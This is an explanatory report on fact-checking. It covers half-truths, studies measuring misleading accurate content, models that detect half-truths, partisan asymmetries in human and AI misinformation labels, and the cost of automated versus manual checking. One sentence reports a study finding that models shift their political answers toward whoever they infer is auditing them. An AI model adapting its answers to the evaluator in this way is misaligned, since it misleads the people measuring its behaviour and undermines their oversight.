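A state might have had 410 murders in the year before its governor took office, 640 in the year she signed a crime law, and 540 in the latest year. The governor says that murders have fallen by 16 per cent since she signed the law. Her opponent says that they have risen by 32 per cent since the year before she took office. A checker with access to the police figures should label both claims "factually correct", but voters who heard only the governor's claim would come away with the opposite idea of her record from those who heard only her opponent's.

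It is reasonable to judge a law from the year it passed and a governor from the year before she took office. But both speakers want listeners to conclude that her policies caused the change, and the figures can't show that. If murders in neighbouring states without the law had fallen by 25 per cent between 2022 and 2025, the governor's 16 per cent fall would look poor. If murders there had risen by half since 2019, criticising her for a 32 per cent rise would look unfair.

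To judge either claim, a checker has to work out what it implies, find the relevant comparison, and decide whether omitting that comparison is serious enough to count against the speaker, which is a matter of degree. PolitiFact could give either claim one of its middle ratings, but a checker with only two labels must either approve the claim or call an accurate number incorrect.

### How much it matters

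Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the best-known estimate, which concerns health rather than elections, in *Science* in 2024. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, they measured how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories changed survey participants' intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine, and had other people rate the headlines for features such as plausibility. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook between January and March 2021, and weighted each prediction by how many people saw the link.

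Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. They were more likely to put people off vaccination when seen, but so few people saw them that they lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One accurate *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid vaccine, reached more than 50 million users, over six times the views of all the flagged links combined.

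The estimate rests on a long extrapolation, from 130 headlines to thousands of links and from what people said in a survey to what they would do. It also measures how much stories discouraged vaccination, whether or not they misled anyone. According to the website VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's negative effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines carry health risks. An accurate warning about a side effect would also lower people's intentions to get vaccinated, and rightly. The story about the doctor's death probably misled many readers, who had no way to weigh one case against millions of uneventful vaccinations, but misleading stories can't account for all of the 2.28 points.

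It would be unwise to apply the figure of 46 to politics. Getting a vaccine is a single decision, and most people had no settled habit to guide it in early 2021, whereas many voters have a long-standing party loyalty and hear from both sides. The difference in exposure is more likely to carry over, because flagged falsehoods reach few people and mainstream news reaches many.

Goel and colleagues' study covers political news as well as health. It draws on posts by a panel of more than 1.6 million US Twitter users from May 2018 to November 2021. The researchers used NewsGuard's ratings to separate outlets that regularly publish false content from reliable ones. They then identified articles from mainstream outlets that users who shared fake news also shared unusually often, given each article's popularity, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets.

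A program reduced each text to short "narratives" of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". It then counted how many of an article's narratives recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had judged false. Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 such narratives, compared with 0.58 for the comparison articles. Part of the gap reflects partisanship, but after the researchers controlled for the audience's politics, co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative. On average, about 121 panel members shared each co-shared article, compared with 58 for each fake one.

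Goel and colleagues suggest that people strategically repurpose mainstream news to spread misleading narratives. Their examples of individual posts support this, but their statistics are weaker evidence, because a person who worries about mail-in ballots may share everything on the subject. The narrative labels are also crude. One of the most common was "russian hack dnc", which is what Robert Mueller's investigation concluded. The same label covered a sentence about whether the Russians "didn't hack the dnc", so the program can put an article that accurately reports the hack under the same narrative as a site that denies it.

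Only a minority of the claims that fact-checkers choose to examine are invented outright. Yi collected 2,216 such messages from 2019 to 2025, 44 per cent of them from politicians and candidates. Of the 2,052 labelled with a main way of misleading, only 16 per cent were fabricated or altered. About 54 per cent relied on unsupported inference, omission or the wrong context, all of which can mislead using accurate statements. Most of the rest exaggerated. Similarly, Adair (2012) reported in *Half-truths fill the air* that 32 per cent of PolitiFact's ratings of campaign advertisements were Half True, compared with 22 per cent of its national ratings overall, presumably because campaigns prefer claims they can defend to reporters.

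### Can a model spot a half-truth?

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth as a claim that is factually accurate but omits evidence that would make its implied message much less plausible. The paper's system, TRACER, rechecks the verdicts of an existing fact-checking program. In the paper's example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this proves her policies work. The evidence confirms a rate of 3.5 per cent, but it also shows that most new jobs were part-time or gig work, that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count, and that hiring was strong in hospitality and retail.

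TRACER first separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out. A language model then writes the claim's implied message, here that the economy is doing well because of the administration. (Tang and colleagues call this the "intent", but it doesn't concern what the speaker knew.) Next, the system lists assumptions the message depends on, such as that the new jobs are good ones, and checks whether the message would still hold if each were false. The part-time jobs and discouraged workers undermine the message, though the growth in hospitality doesn't, so the claim's label changes from True to Half-True.

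The researchers tested TRACER on 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025, merging Mostly True and Half True into one label. Adding it to a method called HiSS raised the share of half-truths caught from 38 to 67 per cent and the F1 for that label from 0.44 to 0.60. Precision barely changed, from 54 to 55 per cent, so nearly half of the claims the system labelled half-true belonged under another label. Overall accuracy rose from 78 to 82 per cent, on a test where always answering "False" would score 75 per cent.

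The test also left out the hardest part of the job, which is working out which facts are missing and finding them. A reporter had already done this, because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles with the paragraphs explaining the verdict removed. A program checking the governor's murder figures would have to identify neighbouring states as a relevant comparison without that help.

Li and colleagues tested a similar skill on news previews (a headline with a picture). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 describe what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the full article, and judge whether the two conclusions differed substantially. They kept 6,000 previews on which both models gave the same verdict, half of them misleading. Human annotators agreed with the labels more than 94 per cent of the time. The tested models could read the full article. The table shows some of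 their results on 1,000 previews, including those of OMGuard, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained for the task.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

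The reasoning versions raised many more false alarms, and Li and colleagues think these versions mistake small, harmless differences for signs of deception. False alarms matter more outside the test, where presumably far fewer than half of previews are misleading. If 50 previews in 1,000 were misleading, the large Qwen model would flag 38 of them along with 38 fair ones. OMGuard would flag 44 misleading previews and 152 fair ones. Real previews would also include the unclear cases that the researchers filtered out.

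Yi tested newer models on a harder version of the problem, giving them a claim and some context but no evidence. They were very good at predicting what a reader would conclude, with Claude Fable 5 matching the reference answer in 97 per cent of cases. They were much worse at identifying whether and how a message misled. Fable 5 had the best macro F1 on this task, 0.52, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.38. On the label "not misleading", their F1 scores were 0.39 and 0.18. Only 63 of the 2,216 messages were recorded as accurate and not misleading, so a few dozen mistakes can lower the score on that label sharply. Even so, a model that can predict what readers will conclude can't judge whether they will be wrong without the facts.

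### A score of 0.66 for true claims

The same weakness appears in the scores that GPT-5.4 mini gave PolitiFact claims in the August 2026 study *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. The scale ran from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), and the model had no web search:

| PolitiFact rating | Claims | Average score |
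|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.66 |
| Mostly True | 134 | 0.76 |
| Mostly False | 200 | 0.87 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.92 |

Because accurate claims scored this high, the model recognised only 52 per cent of the true and mostly true claims at its cut-off of 0.86.

The model's errors on these 67 true claims are more likely to come from its prompt than from something misleading that an accuracy label would miss. PolitiFact reserves True for statements that are accurate and leave out nothing significant, so by its standard these claims weren't half-truths. The prompt's wide definition included missing context, outdated information, jokes that someone might take seriously and unverified claims presented as fact. A model that can't look anything up will find many claims unverified. The full-size GPT-5.4, a better model, made fewer of these mistakes with the same definition, giving True claims a lower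 average of 0.37.

The researchers use the scores as a rough proxy for comparing groups of posts, and describe the posts above the cut-off as classified by the model, not as verified misinformation. This is sensible, but a warning on a single post would need much more evidence.

Looking up more facts can cause errors, because accurate information can mislead models as well as people. In *MisleadQA* (2026), researchers took questions that six models answered correctly unaided and added a statement that was true but didn't apply to the question. In 29 per cent of cases, the models switched to the wrong answer that the statement suggested. Five of them did so on 16 to 26 per cent of questions and the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, on 73 per cent. A fact-checking program could be misled in much the same way by an accurate statistic for the wrong year.

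### How wide should "misinformation" be?

Researchers disagree about whether misleading truths count as misinformation. The philosopher Dan Williams argues against including them by posing a dilemma. If "misinformation" means clear falsehoods, it is a small part of what most people read. If it includes true facts selected or framed misleadingly, it is everywhere, including in good newspapers and academic papers, and experts have no neutral way to identify it. Every statement omits something, so on this view, a person who labels some omissions as misinformation but not others is making a political choice, even if she sincerely believes she is only checking facts.

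The murder figures show why this worry is serious. A checker who thinks tougher sentences work will probably accept the 2022 baseline, and one who doesn't will ask how the figures compare with 2019. Both could defend their choice without getting a number wrong.

Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky, Sander van der Linden and others defended misinformation research in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that the evidence establishes some facts beyond reasonable doubt, such as the absence of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. This is a good answer to the view that all labelling is opinion, but it doesn't address Williams's objection, which is mainly about true statements.

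The stronger argument for a wide category is about harm. Van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko made it in a 2024 *Science* commentary published alongside the vaccine study. If the most influential content is accurate but misleading, a definition limited to falsehoods leaves out most of what worries researchers and platforms. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, takes the wide view too. A narrow definition also lets anyone who misleads with real figures advertise that fact-checkers found nothing wrong.

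Judging whether a claim is misleading is not hopelessly subjective. Consumer regulators have long acted against advertisements that are literally true but give a false impression. Li's annotators agreed closely with one another, although they could read the full article and the doubtful cases had been removed. Political claims are harder to judge because people disagree about which comparison is relevant, whereas an advertisement usually makes one checkable promise about one product.

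Much of the dispute is therefore about what the label does, since calling the governor's claim "misinformation" takes a side on which baseline matters. A note such as "Correct, but murders are still 32 per cent above 2019" gives voters the missing fact and lets them draw their own conclusions. Someone still has to choose which fact to add, so the note reduces the political judgement involved but doesn't remove it.

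X's Community Notes shows a note only when users who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. This is a reasonable way to keep one side from deciding what counts as missing context, but it also holds back notes on the posts people argue about most. In the August 2026 study, posts with a displayed note had an average misleadingness score of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for posts whose notes were still waiting for enough agreement.

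## Do labelling errors fall more on one political side?

In the United States, posts from the political right receive more misinformation labels than posts from the left, and the best evidence suggests that much of the difference comes from what people post. There is little evidence on whether automated checkers also mislabel accurate statements from the right more often than those from the left. The evidence that exists comes from models that are now old, and it suggests a modest gap.

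Arguments about bias often confuse three things that can each happen without the others. A checker may flag one side's content more often, wrongly flag one side's accurate content more often, or choose one side's claims for checking more often.

### Two explanations for the same flags

Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false items (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of accurate ones (its specificity), whichever party they come from. If 10 per cent of party A's items and 20 per cent of party B's are false, the checker flags 18 per cent of A's items and 26 per cent of B's. Accurate items from either party have the same 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged.

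The last column of the table shows the case where B spreads no more falsehoods than A, but the checker labels B's accurate items false more often than A's.

| Per 1,000 items | Party A | Party B, if it spreads more falsehoods | Party B, if the checker is harsher on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| False items flagged | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Accurate items flagged | 90 | 80 | 170 |
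| All flags | 180 | 260 | 260 |

Anyone who sees only the totals can't tell the two versions of party B apart. Forcing the totals to match would be unfair if B really does spread more falsehoods, because the checker could raise A's total to 260 only by flagging 80 more of A's accurate items.

A could also object to the even-handed checker, because half of its flags on A's items are mistakes (90 of 180), compared with 31 per cent of its flags on B's (80 of 260). If an imperfect checker has the same sensitivity and specificity for both parties but their base rates differ, its flags can't be correct equally often for both.

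### Suspensions and low-quality news

The best-known study of unequal sanctions, by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 presidential election, half with the hashtag #VoteBidenHarris2020 and half with #Trump2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 4.5 per cent of the Biden group and 19.6 per cent of the Trump group.

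The researchers then compared the news sites that the two groups had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and by their ratings the Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites. Ratings of the same sites by politically balanced groups of laypeople gave the same result. According to a later article from MIT Sloan, the result held even when only Republican laypeople did the rating. The team found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

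A neutral policy against low-quality news would therefore have affected the Trump group more. The comparison doesn't establish why Twitter suspended any particular account. In January 2021, for instance, Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts for promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. The ratings also apply to whole sites, not individual posts, so they can't be used to measure how often Twitter punished people for accurate posts. Rand stresses that these users don't represent Americans in general, and the researchers don't rule out some bias by the platforms.

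### From a proposed note to a displayed one

In Community Notes, users propose notes on posts and other users then rate the notes, so researchers can separate the choice of posts from the verdict on them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

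| | Republican posters | Democratic posters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of helpful notes | 70% | 30% |

A note needs support from users who usually disagree, and notes on Republican posts succeeded more often. If Democratic note-writers had been targeting Republican posts on weak grounds, their notes should have failed more often. The higher success rate is therefore good evidence that biased selection didn't create the whole gap, but it isn't conclusive, because the average could be higher even if a minority of the notes were weak.

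Democrats wrote more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, so posting volume does not explain why more Republican posts received helpful notes. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans had written 82 per cent of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, at 64 per cent.

### The case that fact-checkers lean

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg both justified the move from professional fact-checkers to Community Notes by saying the professionals were biased against Republicans. JD Vance has also attributed conservatives' trouble with moderators to political bias, according to the libertarian magazine Reason.

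Fact-checkers choose which statements to examine, how much exaggeration to tolerate and which omissions matter. A mostly liberal profession could lean a little to the left in each of these choices, so the critics' case doesn't depend on any checker lying. The choice of a baseline for the governor's murder figures is one such judgement.

The Republican lay raters and the Community Notes results are strong evidence against the claim that bias explains the whole difference, but they don't rule out a smaller bias in the treatment of borderline claims. Laypeople may also rate familiar outlets more highly, which would put newer conservative sites at a disadvantage. They also make political errors. In experiments described in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the party behind a statement helped to predict bias in crowd workers' truth ratings, even when the workers didn't know the party.

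### What a model inherits from its reference

When a fact-checker's verdicts serve as gold labels, its choices, including which claims to check, affect which of a model's answers count as errors. LIAR, the standard collection of PolitiFact claims, has 5,687 statements by Republicans and 4,150 by Democrats, according to *X-CapsNet For Fake News Detection* (2023). PolitiFact didn't choose these statements at random, so neither the totals nor the share of each party's statements that it rated false shows how often that party's statements are false overall.

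LIAR also lists each speaker's record of past ratings. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) warns against giving this record to a model, because PolitiFact may check a politician's few controversial falsehoods and ignore her many dull, accurate statements. The model would then learn to label her statements false too often.

Fact-checkers also choose where to draw the line between an exaggeration and a falsehood. Suppose each party makes 20 equally exaggerated claims, and a fact-checker marks 5 of A's and 15 of B's as false. If an audit uses these labels as the reference, a model that copies them exactly makes no errors and appears perfectly fair. A model that treats the parties alike and marks 10 of each as false appears biased against A because, by these labels, it wrongly flags at least five of A's claims and misses at least five of B's.

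### Do models lean when they judge truth?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness produces a political lean. They trained reward models, which score text so that developers can train a language model to write higher-scoring answers. They trained three sizes of reward model on each of four collections of truths and falsehoods, such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of statements, each made up of a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

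In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. The researchers had already removed the small amount of political content in the training data. They also trained a simple model on short word sequences to test whether style explained the lean, and found this plausible for only one of the four collections. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

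These scores are for political opinions written by GPT-3.5, many of which can't be factually correct or incorrect. On climate, the left-leaning statement may sometimes score higher because it is closer to the scientific evidence, but that explanation is less plausible for unions. A model that gives right-leaning opinions lower scores might also require more evidence to label a right-leaning fact as true, but Fulay and colleagues didn't test this.

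General measures of political lean also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six leading models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of 1,540 survey questions under the usual prompt. The paper attributes part of this lean to models adapting to the person they infer is testing them.

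The choice of evidence could also make verdicts lopsided. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited outlets such as *The Washington Post* and CNN and seldom cited Fox News. The search models that DeVerna and colleagues tested also favoured left-leaning sources. This preference would make the verdicts less accurate only where those outlets got something wrong or left it out.

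### Errors on true statements

The most direct evidence on wrongful flags is in an appendix to *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Older models judged 3,547 statements from the LIAR dataset that PolitiFact had rated true or false. Each model judged every statement four times, once alone, once with the speaker's name, once with the speaker's party, and once with both.

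GPT-4 was right about 71 per cent of the Republican statements and 63 per cent of the Democratic ones, so it looks as if it served Republicans better. But 62 per cent of the Republican statements in the set were false, compared with 44 per cent of the Democratic ones, which helps a model that readily answers "false". The published figures make it possible to work out how often each model rejected a true statement:

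| True statements that the model called false | Democratic, statement alone | Republican, statement alone | Democratic, party given | Republican, party given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 62% | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini | 32% | 39% | 28% | 36% |

(The calculation treats the paper's false-positive figure as the share of all answers in which the model accepted a false statement, which fits the published totals.)

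All three models rejected true Republican statements more often than true Democratic ones, by four to eight percentage points. With about 800 true statements from each party, chance could explain the gap for GPT-3.5 but probably not for the other two. The gap appeared without party labels, and adding them barely changed it.

That doesn't show that the models were prejudiced. They also accepted fewer of the false Republican statements. GPT-4, for example, accepted 9 per cent of them and 14 per cent of the false Democratic ones, so it was more sceptical of Republican statements in general. A model that can't look anything up has to judge a claim by how it sounds, and in this set the claims that sounded Republican were more often false. Judging this way could raise a model's overall accuracy while making it wrong more often about true Republican statements. PolitiFact may also have picked true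 statements that sounded less plausible from one party than from the other.

Jeoung and colleagues point to a larger change in Llama 2's accuracy. When the prompt gave the party, accuracy rose from 48 to 74 per cent on Democratic statements and fell from 60 to 57 per cent on Republican ones. But Llama 2 answered only 1.6 per cent of the Democratic prompts that gave the party, about 23 statements, which is too few to conclude much from the change.

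### Same words, different speaker

Jeoung and colleagues gave the models only each speaker's real party. Attributing the same text to different people is a cleaner test for bias. Germani and Spitale (2025) did this with nationality in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics, each under ten descriptions of its author, for 192,000 ratings in all.

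When no author was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

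*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets the Taiwan case as sensitivity to whether a position fits its source. If factuality labels worked this way, an accurate claim would be most at risk of being mislabelled when it came from an unexpected speaker, such as a Republican praising a Democratic policy. But the models rated their agreement with opinions, not the truth of claims, and the experiment didn't vary US party. The paper also cites a related effect in humans from a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial aphorisms when they came from their own party's politicians.

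An outlet's name also affects models' credibility ratings. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a small model that reads images and text gave very different ratings to the names of the BBC and the *Enquirer*, and the BBC's logo alone raised the outlet's rating. A checker that relies on these cues will mislabel accurate stories more often when they come from outlets with poor reputations.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) measured wrongful flags directly, though in content moderation, where the error is flagging harmless text as harmful. Putting a Republican topic label in front of the text raised the false alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 1.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.2 for GPT-4. With a Democratic label, the increases were 0.4, 0.2 and zero, respectively. These effects are small, but a platform that checks millions of posts would still make many extra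 mistakes.

### Chatbots with a party line

Errors that favour one political side do more damage if people believe them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments from July 2026 in which 705 Americans checked political headlines with deliberately partisan chatbots. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC and was told to reflect left-leaning principles. The other searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart and leaned right. Each had to open with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable and cite a fact-checking site if it could.

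Each participant rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated that headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in random order. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two.

| Average change in trust | Used both chatbots | Chose one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
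| True headline, chatbot said False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot said True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. People might change a rating just because a researcher asks for it twice, but this can't explain why their ratings moved toward the chatbot's verdict.

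He and colleagues found that sharing the chatbot's politics made little difference to participants' trust. The perceived political distance between participant and chatbot had no detectable effect for false headlines, but for true ones, trust rose slightly more when the chatbot was on the participant's side. In a random pair of participants, one with a like-minded chatbot and one with an opposed chatbot, the first would have the bigger rise only a little more often than the second.

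The exception was true headlines that suited the other side. For example, when a conservative read a true headline that was good for Democrats, a chatbot she saw as far to her left raised her trust in the headline less than one she saw as moderate. Even this pattern appeared only in the first experiment, perhaps because most people in the second chose a chatbot they agreed with.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found a clearer drawback to seeming partisan. ChatGPT became less persuasive when researchers told people that it was biased against their party. The study by He and colleagues only listed examples of the outlets each chatbot would use, and an explicit warning is probably harder to ignore.

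The right-leaning chatbot was also somewhat less accurate. It correctly labelled 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one. When they had a choice, 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning chatbot and 89 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning one, much as Republicans on X tend to ask Grok instead of Perplexity. So conservatives were more likely than liberals to choose the less accurate chatbot.

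### Separating errors from base rates

To find out whether errors fall more on one side, researchers need a sample of each party's accurate statements, including those nobody has flagged. They could draw claims on similar topics at random from both parties' speeches and posts, rather than from a fact-checker's archive. Judges with different politics would label each claim without seeing the speaker, the party or the system's verdict. The system would label the same claims, and the researchers would compare the two parties on the share of accurate claims it flagged and the share of false claims it missed.

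If the system flags the same share of accurate claims and the same share of false claims for both parties, but flags one party more overall, the cause is the base rate, meaning the share of each party's claims that are false. If it flags 10 per cent of one party's accurate claims and 15 per cent of the other's, its errors on accurate claims fall more on the second party, whatever the totals are. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size would need about 680 accurate claims from each party. If a fifth of each party's claims are false, that means collecting about 850 claims from each.

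The researchers could then run every claim through the system twice more, attributing it once to a Democrat and once to a Republican. If the verdict changes with the party more often than it does when they repeat an identical prompt, the party label is affecting the verdict. Any gap that remains when the speaker is hidden must come from something else, such as the wording, the subject or the evidence the system finds.

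Reporting results separately for claims on which left-leaning and right-leaning judges agreed would also help. If the gap appeared only on claims they disagreed about, the dispute would be mostly about how much exaggeration or missing context to tolerate. A gap on the agreed claims would be much harder to defend, because the system would be rejecting statements that judges from both sides accept as true.

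## Is automated labelling cheaper than manual fact-checking once its errors are counted?

A language model with web search can check a claim or an article for between about one cent and a few tens of cents, while a person's verdict costs from about $20 to well over $1,000. How much of that saving remains once the model's errors are counted depends mostly on what share of the items are false and whether a person checks the model's flags before anyone publishes them.

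### What people cost

Professional fact-checkers take hours or days to reach a verdict, according to Arya and colleagues, and PolitiFact's output is roughly consistent with this. PolitiFact added about 1,400 items a year to its archive between 2007 and 2024, and it now has 20 to 25 journalists and editors. That comes to one item per person every three or four working days. The estimate is crude because partner newsrooms wrote some of the items, the number of staff has changed, and staff also do other work.

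*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, values manual fact-checking at $55.11 an hour. This is the average US rate for professional editing, which the study uses because its source doesn't list fact-checking separately. At that rate, a PolitiFact item costs around $1,500. The institute assumes a short note on a social media post takes between 20 minutes and two hours, which would cost $18 to $110.

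Few people do manual fact-checking, and the field has started to shrink. For the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. One that stopped was *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which the newspaper dropped after Glenn Kessler took a buyout.

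The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. About three-quarters had budgets under $500,000, 62 per cent had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38 per cent cut staff during 2025. Meta, which paid outside organisations to check posts, provided an average of 45.5 per cent of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3 per cent in 2025. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found nearly 160 projects in Meta's programme early in 2025, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. Meta ended the programme in the United States that year, but PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) reports that many of the programmes in other countries are still running.

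With so few fact-checkers, most of the harm from relying on manual checking comes from claims that never get checked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They found one for 63 of the rumours (47 per cent). The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79 per cent of the posts spreading a rumour were already up by then. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being unable to vote. Actual coverage is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as unbiased and highly credible.

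### What models cost

*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) itemises the cost of a system that checks claims made up of text and a picture. For each claim, the model, GPT-5.1, reads about 11,000 tokens (word fragments) and writes about 1,150, which costs 1.3 cents. A reverse image search adds 0.3 cents. Copying the text of the web pages it finds can add up to five cents per picture, but free software does this about as well.

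In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) put the cost of checking a text-only claim at about three cents for GPT-4o with web search and one cent for their own system, which runs on a small model. Their system took 66 seconds per claim on a data-centre graphics processor and was right 76 per cent of the time, on a test set where always answering "refuted" would have scored 61 per cent.

Checking whole articles costs more. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up the claims in each article, which cost over 20 cents an article, about two-thirds of it for search. (Chatrath and colleagues needed only two seconds of computing per article, but their models looked nothing up.) Huang and colleagues mainly studied how the cost of checking compares with the cost of writing misinformation. They had seven models write thousands of false or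 misleading articles, and found that writing a hard-to-check one cost between a third and a 169th as much as checking it. Someone trying to overwhelm an automated checker can therefore spend much less than the checker does, and could overwhelm a human checker far more easily.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of false articles and passes 90 per cent of accurate ones, and a platform runs it on 100,000 articles, of which 2 per cent are false. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 false articles and 9,800 of the 98,000 accurate ones, so only 15.5 per cent of its 11,600 flags are correct. If half of the articles were false, the same model would flag 45,000 false articles and 5,000 accurate ones, and 90 per cent of its flags would be correct.

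In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of false items the model catches and *c* the share of accurate items it passes,

precision = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

The table shows the precision for a model that catches 90 per cent of false items.

| Items that are false | Precision if it passes 90% of accurate items | Precision if it passes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.6% | 21% |
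| 2% | 15.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

If 2 per cent of articles are false, the model would have to pass 99.8 per cent of accurate articles for nine in ten of its flags to be right. Catching more falsehoods would hardly help, because a model that caught every false article but still flagged a tenth of the accurate ones would be right in 17 per cent of its flags.

By the same arithmetic, a pass is very reliable when falsehoods are rare. Of the 88,400 articles that the model passes in the first example, 99.8 per cent are accurate, but 98 per cent of all the articles in that example were accurate to begin with.

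### How many items are false?

Measured base rates of misinformation range from well under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on who chose the items. In Allen, Watts and Rand's vaccine study, flagged links received 0.3 per cent of views, but that is a minimum because fact-checkers never looked at most links. Wilde and colleagues' judge rated no more than 4.3 per cent of the claims in chatbots' answers as false. Rates are highest in fact-checkers' archives. For example, about 91 per cent of the PolitiFact claims used to test GPT-5.4 mini were false or mostly false.

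Wack and Warren estimated how many of the posts that readers doubt are true. They took a 10 per cent sample of the replies from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true, using phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4 per cent of them true. When they used a Perplexity model's judgements on a sample of the posts as the reference, the share was 50.2 per cent. It varied little by topic and was 52 per cent for politics and government. The actual share could be several points away, because the verdicts come from a chatbot and another fifth of the posts that got an answer were "mixed". Still, about half of the posts that people doubt enough to ask about seem to be accurate.

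A model that checks only the posts people ask about would therefore face a base rate near 50 per cent, and nearly 90 per cent of its flags would be right if it kept the accuracy assumed above. Its accuracy would probably be lower, because doubted posts are likely to be harder to judge than average, and GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged nearly half of PolitiFact's accurate claims.

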